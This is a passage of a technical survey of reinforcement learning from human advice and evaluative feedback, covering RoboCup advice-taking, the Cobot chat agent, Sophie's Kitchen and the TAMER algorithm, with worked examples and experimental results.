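Maclin and colleagues tested the method on BreakAway, a small game in the RoboCup robot football simulator. Two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. A goal earns 2, a missed shot 0, and losing the ball or running out of time −1. Attackers who choose at random score in fewer than 3% of games. The researchers themselves advised the attackers to shoot in the situation described above, and to pass when far from goal if a teammate was closer to it and clear of the goalkeeper. Over ten runs of 25,000 games, agents with this advice ended with a significantly higher average reward than agents without advice and agents given advice about the size of Q-values ($p < 0.001$ in both cases).

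The comparison with no advice is fairly strong, since Maclin and colleagues tuned $C$ for the agents without advice and barely tuned the advice penalties. The comparison between the two kinds of advice is weaker because their content also differed. One group was advised that shooting and passing were each better than the other five actions in certain situations, while the other received one rule about each of the six actions.

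### What deliberately bad advice did

The group later tested the soft constraints with deliberately wrong advice. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, reversed the inequalities in their own rules, advising attackers to pass backwards, shoot from far away at a narrow angle, and move instead of shooting when close to the goal. Agents that received only this advice did worse than unadvised ones at first but recovered completely within the 5,000 games of the test.

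In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2009), other agents received the bad advice together with rules that a program had extracted from games of a different football task. Averaged over 25 runs, the bad advice cancelled the significant benefit of the extracted rules, but these agents did no worse than agents that learned without help. Torrey and colleagues concluded that users needn't worry about giving perfect advice.

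This recovery seems a little too reassuring. The penalty for ignoring advice fades on a schedule whether the advice is good or bad, so part of the recovery was built in. The agent can also learn quickly that shooting from far away is a mistake, because it does so often and rarely scores. Advice that is wrong only in a few rare situations would be harder to correct from experience, and human advice is more likely to be wrong in that way than to be the opposite of the truth.

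In the 2009 experiments, the researchers' own shooting rule set a maximum distance of 10 units. One rule that a program extracted from successful games set a minimum distance of 6 and required an angle of at least 52 degrees. The researchers hadn't expected this, but it made sense to them afterwards. An attacker presumably only gets such a wide angle when the goal is fairly close, so a rule that requires the angle doesn't need a maximum distance.

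### Advice in English

People still had to write all these rules in a formal notation. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted to let ordinary users give advice in English. They built a translator and a learner that takes advice.

The translator turned English into CLang, a formal language that teams in a RoboCup competition used to coach simulated players. To train it, the researchers translated 500 CLang statements by several teams into English. From these pairs, a program learned rules for replacing English phrases with pieces of CLang. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", the translator replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action. It then combines the action with the player who should perform it, and joins this instruction to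 the condition to form a rule. The translator got about a third of the sentences it hadn't seen completely right and most of the rest mostly right. These sentences were the researchers' translations of finished rules, so they were probably tidier than what a spectator would say.

The learner played keepaway, in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-by-20-metre square. Its Q-values estimated how long the team would keep the ball. When a rule applied, the program added 2 to an action's Q-value if the rule recommended the action, or subtracted 2 if the rule advised against it. This amounts to look-ahead advice with a fixed potential. The agent could unlearn a bad rule by adjusting its estimate in the opposite direction.

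Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four rules after watching the players make mistakes, and compared five runs with each rule against five without:

| Rule | Effect on how long the team kept the ball |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer |
| Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field that has no opponents | Longer |
| Pass if no opponent is in the path of the ball | Somewhat longer |
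| Don't pass along the edge of the field | No consistent gain |

The advice that worked improved the players' final performance but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't make them learn faster. Combining rules generally worked less well than using one alone, perhaps because two rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out. The researchers had given the players all-round vision so that the program could always tell whether a rule applied.

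They wrote the four rules in CLang and reported no test in which a learner received advice translated from English. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few first thoughts from knowledgeable observers can help, but it doesn't show how much a learner would gain from translated advice when about two in three translations contain some error.

### Spending a limited number of suggestions

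Najar and Chetouani call rules like these general advice, which a trainer can write down before learning starts. Suggesting single actions during play needs no rule language, but it takes the trainer's time at every step. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) asked when a teacher should give advice if it can do so only a fixed number of times.

Their teacher was a program that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning. It could see the student's states and actions, but not its Q-values. To decide whether a state was worth a suggestion, the teacher used its own Q-function to calculate how much the choice of action mattered there:

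$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the corridor, with the Q-values for always going right, this importance is 0.073 in cell 1 and 0.19 in cell 4, so a teacher with one suggestion left should save it for cell 4. Torrey and Taylor compared four rules, three of which use a threshold $t$ for importance:

| Rule | When the teacher suggests an action |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In every state until the budget runs out |
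| Importance advising | When $I(s) \ge t$ |
| Mistake correcting | When $I(s) \ge t$ and the student has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When $I(s) \ge t$ and the teacher predicts a wrong action |

In predictive advising, the teacher trains a classifier on the student's recent behaviour. Mistake correcting only works if the student announces each move beforehand, so Torrey and Taylor treated it mainly as an upper bound.

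In Pac-Man, the teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. Agents given 16 simple features of the maze learned to score about 2,600 points on average, while those given 7 carefully designed features reached about 3,800. When both teacher and student had the 16 features, all four rules sped up learning, and predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting. When both had the 7 better features, every rule except early advising brought a significant gain. A student with a harder policy to learn benefited more when the teacher spread its suggestions over 20 to 100 games.

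Weaker teachers with 16 features also sped up the learning of stronger students with 7, but only when the teachers focused on actual or predicted mistakes. The students that learned faster later outperformed their teachers. None of the teachers slowed a student's learning.

The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The teacher could make 100 suggestions. Mistake correcting and importance advising had small advantages, but predictive advising was often no better than early advising, because the teacher predicted the student's action correctly only about half the time.

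Two choices in the experiments favoured advice. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, whereas early advising had no threshold to tune. They also started the students' Q-values low. A student whose values start high keeps trying unexplored actions, so it is slow to repeat what the teacher suggested.

Torrey and Taylor introduced the budget with human *students* in mind, whose patience is limited, and wrote that human error was not an important issue with their teachers, which were programs. A human trainer has no Q-function to calculate importance from. She could probably recognise a dangerous moment in Pac-Man by eye, but the important moments in Mountain Car are less obvious. She would also usually notice a mistake only after the agent had made it. By then she could no longer suggest a better action, but she could still say that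 the last one was bad.

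## People's praise and blame as ordinary reward, 2001 to 2008

The easiest way to use evaluative feedback is to treat it as the reward in an existing algorithm. In Q-learning, for example, a researcher can let a person set the reward $r$ after an action by pressing a button. The update rule stays the same because its calculation doesn't depend on whether $r$ came from the environment or a person. In the early 2000s, researchers began to do roughly this with trainers who hadn't built the system.

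Some early attempts at training by reward borrowed clicker training from dog trainers, who first pair a clicking sound with food until the click works as a reward by itself, and then click at the moment the dog does something right. In 2002, Kaplan and colleagues trained a robot dog this way, and Blumberg and colleagues trained a simulated one, which could learn sequences of several actions and link them to spoken cues. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that neither group used an explicit measure of performance, and that it was unclear whether the methods would carry over to more complex tasks.

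### Cobot and its nine actions

Much better data came from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users type commands to talk to, hug or wave at one another. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually had between 5 and 20 people in it. At first Cobot only responded to people, by chatting or by reporting statistics about who interacted with whom. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues then let it act on its own initiative and used reinforcement learning to choose its actions (*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000).

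Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent
- start a topic, either by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political section of the *Boston Globe* (four actions)
- start a "roll call" with a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation (two actions)
- comment on the state of the room, for example that it was quiet
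- introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it

Roll calls were a local game. If someone said she was tired of Monica Lewinsky, another user might announce a roll call for everyone who felt the same way, and those who did would join in.

Isbell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write rules for when each of these actions was welcome, so they gave Cobot no task reward and let users' feedback alone define good behaviour. Anyone could type a `reward` or `punish` command at any time. The researchers also counted some gestures that users already made to one another and had long made to Cobot, so a hug gave it a smaller positive reward and a spank a smaller negative one.

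The learning algorithm applied all feedback to the last action it had chosen. But Cobot also replied to people between these actions, so if a user spanked it for a silly reply, the algorithm recorded a punishment for the last roll call or newspaper quotation. Isbell and colleagues accepted these mistakes as noise.

### A separate learner for each user

The people in the Living Room wanted different things from Cobot. A single learner could have included who was present in its description of the state, but there were about 250 users to track, and each one would double the number of possible combinations. There was also very little training data, which Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, put at fewer than 700 examples a month. They also thought users would stop giving feedback if they didn't see it have an effect fairly soon.

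Cobot ran a separate learner for each user, with its own value function, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for whoever was in the room. This stopped a few enthusiasts from training Cobot for everyone else. Suppose one user's policy chooses a roll call 99% of the time, and another user has no preference, so their policy chooses one of the two roll calls 2 times in 9, or 22% of the time. If the mixture gives both users equal weight, Cobot starts a roll call about 61% of the time while both are present. When the first user leaves, this drops to 22%, no matter how much feedback the first user has given.

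Each learner represented the situation as a list of features, including how active its user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, which kinds of gestures had been common lately, and whether Cobot had already used its current roll-call phrase. Each feature had nine weights, one per action, all starting at zero. A positive weight made an action more likely when the feature was present. One feature was always on while the user was in the room, so its weights recorded what the user liked regardless of circumstances.

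### Five months of rewards and punishments

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. In all, 254 users gave feedback, and 3,171 of the actions received some, which is about one in twenty. Most of these users soon lost interest: 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For the vast majority, the learned policy stayed close to a random choice among the nine actions. Two of the most active trainers, whom Isbell and colleagues called User M and User S, had clearer tastes:

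| | User M | User S |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the user rewarded or punished | 594 | 69 |
| Preferred action | Roll calls | Comments on the room |
| Probability under the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Probability under a random choice | 0.22 | 0.11 |

User S's 69 responses noticeably shifted Cobot's behavior, but it still chose other actions most of the time. So even a simple, steady preference among nine actions took more feedback to learn than nearly all users were willing to give.

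A few users' preferences seemed to depend on the situation. To detect this, the researchers treated each feature's nine weights as a vector and measured its angle to the vector for the always-on feature. A small angle meant that the feature pushed Cobot towards the same actions as usual. User O's angle was 40 degrees for features that tracked recent roll calls. This user seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been many or Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P had followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there, usually alone, and apparently wanted different behaviour there than in the Living Room. The researchers supported these readings with their own informal observations of the users.

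A reinforcement learner's average reward normally rises when it is succeeding, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations. Novelty mattered a great deal in LambdaMOO, so an action that people enjoyed at first could later annoy them. Users also gave less feedback, both positive and negative, once Cobot was doing what they wanted. Users M and S both responded less and less often over the five months, even though Cobot was learning to match their tastes. The researchers concluded that average reward was an inadequate, and perhaps inappropriate, measure of success with human trainers.

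They used two other measures. The first compared each policy with the feedback behind it, and for User M the two rankings of the nine actions agreed almost perfectly. The second compared Cobot's behaviour when a user was present with its behaviour overall, and for both M and S it shifted strongly towards the user's preferences. Because each policy was trained on one user's feedback and applied only while that user was in the room, these results confirm only that the algorithm worked as intended with real, messy data. They don't show whether User M still enjoyed roll calls in October, since a satisfied user and a bored one may both stop responding.

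### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

With Cobot there was no correct behaviour to compare the feedback with. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave people a definite task to teach and recorded everything they did. In their game, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, transferring the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie can turn left or right between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earn a reward of −1 from the game and restart the task.

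Sophie was an ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The trainer sent it a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for a positive message, shown in green, or down for a negative one, shown in red. Sophie didn't wait for these messages. A trainer could also click on an object first to show that the message was about it. The algorithm treated these rewards like any others, so the clicks only helped the researchers work out what people meant.

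The 18 participants varied widely in their experience with machine learning. The researchers told them that they could only send Sophie feedback, not tell it what to do. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and received $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task it could then do alone. All but one succeeded. Feeding people's reward into a standard algorithm therefore worked well enough for this task, but it lost much of what the participants were trying to communicate.

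### Rewards for what hadn't happened yet

If people had used object-specific rewards as feedback, each reward should have referred to the object Sophie had just used, but for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half of these rewards did. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a clearer case, in which Sophie was facing the shelf and the trainer rewarded an empty bowl or tray on it. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so the researchers took the reward as a request to use it next. This happened with 15 participants. Some of them may have been confused, since several said in interviews that they hadn't understood what the object rewards did, but many others said they had used them to point Sophie to the right object.

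Suppose Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf, where all five objects are standing. It can pick up any of the five or turn left or right, which makes seven actions. The trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1. If all the Q-values are zero, the algorithm makes this update:

$$Q(\text{table}, \text{turn to shelf}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.3\,[1 + 0.75 \times 0 - 0] = 0.3$$

The value of turning to the shelf is now higher, but the value of picking up the bowl is still zero, and Sophie's chance of picking it up next is still one in seven. If it turns back to the table and the trainer tries the same thing again, the program raises the value of turning to the shelf even more.

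The participants also gave much more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that Sophie had earned more praise as it improved, but most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before it was behaving correctly. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback, and the researchers suggested that people might feel bad about punishing it. They also suggested that, because a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to punishment, people may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring them and stopped punishing it.

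As training went on, many people stopped using the object-specific rewards after noticing, correctly, that they made no difference. The total number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 over the whole session and rose during the first three quarters of training. The researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. In interviews, participants said they had given more feedback once they realised it was working. To them, Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps, usually after a failure and a restart. Increasing rewards later suits a Q-learner poorly, because it benefits more from rewards early in training.

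Feedback to Cobot, by contrast, had declined, probably because the circumstances were different. Sophie's trainers were in a laboratory for a single session, and their payment depended on a goal that Sophie hadn't reached yet. Cobot's trainers were volunteers in a chat room over five months, and some of them already had what they wanted. In both cases, though, the amount of feedback people gave depended on what they thought the learner had learned.

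### A redesigned Sophie

After watching people play, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the agent: it would accept guidance as well as feedback, show the trainer what it was about to do, and respond to errors. About 200 people took part in follow-up studies, which included modified versions of the game.

The guidance channel let trainers explicitly steer Sophie's future actions, which they had been trying to do with reward. In Najar and Chetouani's terms, guidance concerns future actions and feedback concerns past ones. Thomaz and Breazeal's version of guidance suggests a limited set of the available actions. At the shelf, a trainer can reduce seven options to one by drawing Sophie's attention to the bowl. Guidance affects only what Sophie tries next, so a bad suggestion wastes a move and Sophie then learns from the result, whereas a misplaced reward directly changes its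 Q-values.

Sophie looked towards an object before acting on it, to show the trainer what it might do next. The trainer could then step in before a mistake, and could more easily see when guidance was unnecessary.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) found that negative feedback is about both what the agent has done and what it should do next. A trainer who punishes Sophie for picking up the spoon may well want it to put the spoon down. The redesigned agent therefore used the undo response, which reversed its last action after a negative reward if possible. Putting an object down reverses picking it up, and turning left reverses turning right, but adding eggs to the bowl has no obvious reverse.

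Undoing a bad move should speed up learning for the reason Whitehead gave in 1991, that the agent is back in the state where it can use the comment. It also clearly shows the trainer that the punishment had an effect, which an ordinary Q-learner's update doesn't.

MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on the whole project, reports that agents with the undo response learned faster. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a separate channel for encouragement, the numbers of positive and negative rewards became more even. This supports the idea that some of the earlier praise was meant to motivate Sophie rather than to judge its last action. On its own project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab group also reports that an agent designed around these habits learns more quickly and effectively.

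The redesign did not include training for the people teaching the agent. Better instructions might not have helped much, since most participants in the first study used their messages for guidance even though they had been clearly told that the messages were feedback. But each new channel had to suit the game. Pointing works in a kitchen where nearly every action involves an object, but it would be less useful for teaching Cobot when to keep quiet.

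### Where human reward breaks the model

A Markov decision process assumes a reward function $R(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and action and stays the same throughout learning. The rewards that people gave Cobot and Sophie depended on more than that. In shorthand:

$$r_t = H(s_t,\, a_t,\, \hat{a}_{t+1},\, h_t,\, \hat{\pi}_t)$$

Here $\hat{a}_{t+1}$ is the action the trainer hopes to see next, $h_t$ is what the trainer remembers of earlier events, and $\hat{\pi}_t$ is how the trainer thinks the agent currently behaves.

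A designer can deal with some of this by using the guidance channel, which moves much of $\hat{a}_{t+1}$ out of the reward, or by adding parts of the history to the state. Isbell and colleagues did the latter when they gave Cobot features for recent roll calls, which let it learn that User O disliked repetition. Adding history only works for the parts that the designer thinks of, and Cobot had no feature for how tired people were of it.

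The trainer's idea of the agent is harder to handle because the agent's learning changes it. Q-learning is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy only if the reward function is fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a trainer who stops praising an action once the agent has mastered it. Researchers later designed algorithms for feedback that depends on the agent's current policy.

Silence causes a related problem, since a standard learner treats it as a reward of 0. For example, an agent in the corridor might have a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0. Its trainer praises every step right from cell 3 until that action's value is close to 1, then stops because the agent has clearly understood. Each unpraised step halves the value, which falls to about 0.06 after four steps. If the trainer then accidentally sends a +1 after a step left, the value of going left rises from 0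 to 0.5, and the agent starts going the wrong way, so it seems to the trainer to have forgotten the lesson.

If people give more praise than blame in a task that ends when the agent succeeds, the agent may collect more reward by not finishing. Later experiments found agents going round in loops for this reason.

Knox and colleagues questioned whether a learner should add up future human rewards. A task reward for checkers might be 0 until the end of the game, so the learner has to work out which moves led to the win. A person can object to a bad move immediately because she already expects it to lose the game. Knox and colleagues conjectured that her feedback is already a judgement of the action's long-term value, and that a learner can therefore choose actions just by predicting it. Their system, TAMER, is based on this idea.

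## TAMER: learning a model of the trainer's judgement, 2008 to 2013

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008) based it on the idea that a trainer who comments on an action has already considered its consequences, so her feedback is delayed only by the time she needs to form an opinion and press a key.

### Feedback as a label

If that is right, the agent has an easier problem than a reinforcement learner. It has a list of actions with a number beside each and only has to learn to predict the numbers. This is supervised learning, the same kind of problem as learning to recognise animals from labelled photographs.

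Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of it, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

A reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0 would choose the same way, since it ignores all later reward. Cobot and Sophie instead treated people's feedback as ordinary reward and took future reward into account.

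Suppose a trainer answers every step to the right in the corridor with +1 and every step to the left with −1, and all the estimates start at zero. In a new cell the agent has no preference, so it goes left half the time. A single −1 makes it go right on its next visit. The first run takes 7.5 moves on average, compared with 20 for an agent without help. In the corridor of fifty cells it takes about 98, compared with 2,450. In the second run the agent goes straight to the goal, whereas the Q-learner's entry for cell 1 stayed at zero until the fourth episode.

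This takes effort from the trainer, who has to judge every step. If she praised only the agent's arrival in cell 5, the agent would learn to go right from cell 4 but nothing about the other three cells, because with a discount factor of 0 the praise isn't carried back to earlier steps.

The agent also never receives the task reward. The trainer's approval alone defines correct behaviour, so she can teach the agent anything its model can represent, including her own mistakes.

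The idea that people's feedback takes later effects into account was still a conjecture. In their 2009 design principles, Knox and colleagues counted TAMER's success at Tetris as support for it. This support is indirect, because the experiment didn't compare TAMER with an agent that added up the same feedback over time.

### The algorithm

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the algorithm in a general form. At each time step, the agent does the following:

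1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last step.
2. If she has, it compares her number with the one it predicted and corrects its model. If she hasn't, it leaves the model alone.
3. It observes the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The model can be any supervised learner that accepts new examples one at a time. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w^\top f(s,a)$, where $f(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and the action. When the trainer sends the number $h$, the agent changes the weights as follows:

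$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[h - w^\top f(s,a)\big]\,f(s,a)$$

The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of it to correct. In the 2008 version, $\alpha$ was the only number the researchers had to tune by hand.

Tetris shows why features matter. Pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a board 10 cells wide and 20 high. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Knox and Stone put the number of possible states above $2^{200}$, so an agent that kept a table entry for each state would almost never use the same entry twice. Their agent instead uses features that describe how a placement changes the board, such as how many holes it leaves under other blocks.

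In an illustrative example with two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column, both weights start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that leaves one hole and makes the tallest column two cells higher, and the trainer sends −1. The weights become −0.1 for holes and −0.2 for height. For the next piece, the model predicts −0.2 for a flat placement that adds one cell of height and no holes, and −0.5 for one that adds the same height and three holes. The agent chooses the flat placement. Because the same weights apply to every board, the single key press also affects how the agent ranks placements on other boards.

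The update may have been wrong to lower the weight for height, since the trainer perhaps objected only to the hole. Later feedback can correct this. If she now praises the flat placement with +1, the error is 1.2 and the weight for height goes back up to −0.08, while the weight for holes doesn't change.

As Whitehead had suspected, a learner that generalises in this way can use a comment immediately. The model resembles Whitehead's running average of the critic's comments, except that he added the average to Q-values and Knox and Stone used no Q-values.

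### Silence, rising standards and exploration

A TAMER agent ignores silence because the trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because she is satisfied. So it keeps what it has learned when the praise stops, unlike the standard learner in the corridor. With the same learning rate, its estimate for going right would stay at 1, and an accidental +1 for a step left would raise the estimate for going left only to 0.5. But some trainers may use silence to mean that a move was good or bad, and an agent that skips every silent step loses that information.

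Knox and Stone also expected trainers to become stricter over time. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will first reward it for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. Knox and Stone hadn't tested whether people treat software agents this way, though the decline in feedback to Cobot seemed to fit. As a precaution, they recommended learners that can follow a changing target. The weight update above does this because each new piece of feedback changes the weights.

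The model doesn't have to match the trainer's numbers exactly. It only has to put the actions in the same order:

$$\hat{H}(s,a_1) > \hat{H}(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

An agent that meets this condition behaves as it would if it knew $H$. This helps because an agent that learns in small steps from a few games' worth of feedback often ends up with estimates well short of the trainer's real values. The condition also shows when stricter standards would do harm. If a trainer gives less praise for the best action but still more than for any other, the agent's behaviour doesn't need to change. But if she begins to punish that action because she now expects something better, the agent may switch to a worse one until she punishes that too.

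An agent that always takes the action it rates highest would normally explore poorly, which is why Q-learners sometimes act at random. Knox and Stone found that their agents didn't need random actions. Each time the trainer punishes an action, the agent lowers its rating of that action, until another is rated higher and the agent tries that instead. In effect, the trainer directs the exploration. This fails if there is a good action that she doesn't know about or can't evaluate. Once she is content with what the agent does, nothing will prompt it to look for a better action.

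Knox and colleagues also tried to predict feedback from the state alone, and the agent didn't noticeably learn. They thought this was because the trainer would have to supply too much information. If the model covers only states, her feedback has to rank all of them correctly, which is nearly impossible even in a fairly small task. If it also covers actions, her feedback only has to rank the best action in each state above the others.

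### Which action a key press refers to

In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could give feedback on each placement. Many tasks are too fast for this. Knox and Stone judged from experience that trainers have plenty of time when actions are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several actions per second. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, their agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer saw a mistake and pressed the key, the agent had taken two or three more actions.

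In 2008, Knox and Stone had suggested giving the most recent action the most credit and earlier ones exponentially less. But nobody can see, judge and respond to an action in a twentieth of a second, so that rule would favour an action the trainer can't have meant. In 2009 they used a probability distribution over the trainer's delay instead. They assumed that each signal refers to a single action and gave every recent time step credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the signal, and $f$ is the density of the delay, then

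$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad t_0 = 0$$

For Mountain Car they took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so each second in that window has a density of 2.5. Suppose that the last five steps began 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 seconds before the signal:

| Step began (seconds before the signal) | Time inside the window (seconds) | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
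| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The agent blends the features of these steps in proportion to their credit, $F = \sum_i c_i f_i$, and makes one update for the blend:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[h - w^\top F\big]\,F$$

The blending usually does little harm, because the car pushes in one direction for many steps in a row and all the steps with credit contain the same action. Problems arise when the car changes direction. Suppose the car pushed left during the two oldest steps in the table and has pushed right since, and the trainer sends +1 because she liked the change. Pushing left receives 0.625 of the credit and pushing right only 0.375. Further praise while the car pushes right can correct this.

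The window came from studies of how fast people respond. In 1984 William Hockley had measured how long people take to search a display and press a button, which is similar to what a trainer does. The distribution of their response times rises steeply to a peak and then tails off slowly, so Knox and colleagues suggested modelling it with a gamma distribution, which has the same shape. They also proposed testing each trainer's response time in advance and adjusting the distribution to fit her. Without such a test, if a trainer regularly takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the agent will credit all her feedback to the wrong moments, and more data won't correct the error.

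A distribution over delays can't account for feedback about future actions. Most of Sophie's trainers had rewarded objects that they wanted it to use next, and Knox and colleagues expected TAMER's trainers to do similar things. For example, a dog owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake wants to stop the dog from eating it. Knox and colleagues thought an agent could benefit from such signals if it showed what it was about to do, but they saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions, and TAMER gave all of it to past actions.

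### Nine people teach Tetris

In the Tetris experiment, nine people trained agents with two keys, one for praise and one for blame. Five of them knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. The researchers told them to get the agent to clear as many lines as possible per game, but did not explain its features or how it learned.

By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with results that other groups had published for agents that learned without a person:

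| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The cross-entropy method and the genetic algorithm try out many sets of weights, keep those that play well and generate new ones from them, without predicting rewards. They take hundreds of games to start improving, but eventually play thousands of times better than TAMER.

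The three games leave out the trainers' own practice. Each person had already trained two agents, and the figures come from the third. That agent started from nothing, but the trainer had by then learned what it responded to. A first-time trainer might well do worse, and a full account of the human effort would include all three runs.

The comparison somewhat favors TAMER in other ways. According to Knox and Stone, policy iteration started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game, so the zero in the table is questionable. An earlier version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected it because its play had collapsed by the fifth. Still, Knox and Stone found no other agent that came close to the TAMER agent after three games and kept its skill.

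Trainers gave more and more feedback up to the third game and then much less. Most had stopped by the end of the fifth because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. After that, the agents played with fixed policies and their scores varied by chance. The highest score, 809 lines, came in game 9 and would by itself have added about 90 lines to an average over nine agents.

Knox and Stone plotted the two groups of trainers separately, but only to show that people without technical training could use the method. They said a real comparison would need much more data and controls for people's backgrounds. Four people are enough to establish that a non-programmer can train a Tetris agent this way, but not that non-programmers do it as well as experts.

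Although the trainers were not experts, the system still depended on expert knowledge. The agent described the board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes, that researchers had developed in the 1990s for earlier Tetris programs. A trainer who disliked holes could teach this quickly because the agent already counted them. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later addressed the problem of high-dimensional states.

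### Mountain Car against a tuned opponent

Knox and Stone ran their own comparison for Mountain Car, so this test is better controlled. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes. The researchers treated the first agent as practice and combined the results for the second and third. The task reward was −1 per time step, so an agent scored higher by reaching the top of the hill sooner. As in Tetris, the researchers told the trainers what counted as success, and the agents never saw the score.

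Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that was known to do well on this task. Sarsa used the same features as TAMER and learned from the task reward. They tuned one version for the best total after 3 episodes and another for the best total after 20, adjusting one setting at a time over at least fifty rounds, which makes Sarsa a strong baseline. Sarsa's learning time excludes the games played during tuning, just as TAMER's excludes the practice runs.

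On average, the TAMER agents consistently did better than the version of Sarsa tuned for 3 episodes. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents had the best cumulative score. Their advantage was much smaller than in Tetris, as one would expect in a task that a reinforcement learner can solve quickly by itself.

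The trainer made a clear difference. Agents trained by the five most successful people consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa. Those trained by the five least successful, a quarter of the trainers, did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes, so a user with one of these trainers might have been better off without one. Some of the gap between the two groups must be luck, since Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers by their results in the same experiment, but an average over trainers may still describe few of them well.

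The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. This agrees with the Tetris result, but again the groups were small and the researchers didn't test the difference.

### Why the agents stopped improving

Some programs that far exceeded TAMER's final Tetris score used much the same features and also combined them in a weighted sum. So an agent can clear hundreds of thousands of lines with the right weights, but the trainers' feedback didn't lead TAMER's agents to them.

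Perhaps the trainers didn't know enough. Knox and Stone expected a TAMER agent's performance to be limited by what its trainer could tell it. An average player can see that a hole is bad, but probably can't tell which of two tidy placements will turn out better 10,000 pieces later, and the best programs were playing games of that length. That would also limit the original argument, since the feedback can reflect only the consequences the trainer foresees.

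Knox and Stone suspected the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa also make small corrections with a fixed step size, and researchers had repeatedly failed to get them to play Tetris well. They also suggested that a weighted sum may be good enough to rank placements but too simple to predict a person's feedback. A program that searches directly for good weights only needs to rank placements well, whereas a TAMER agent tries to match the trainer's numerical feedback, which may make its ranking worse.

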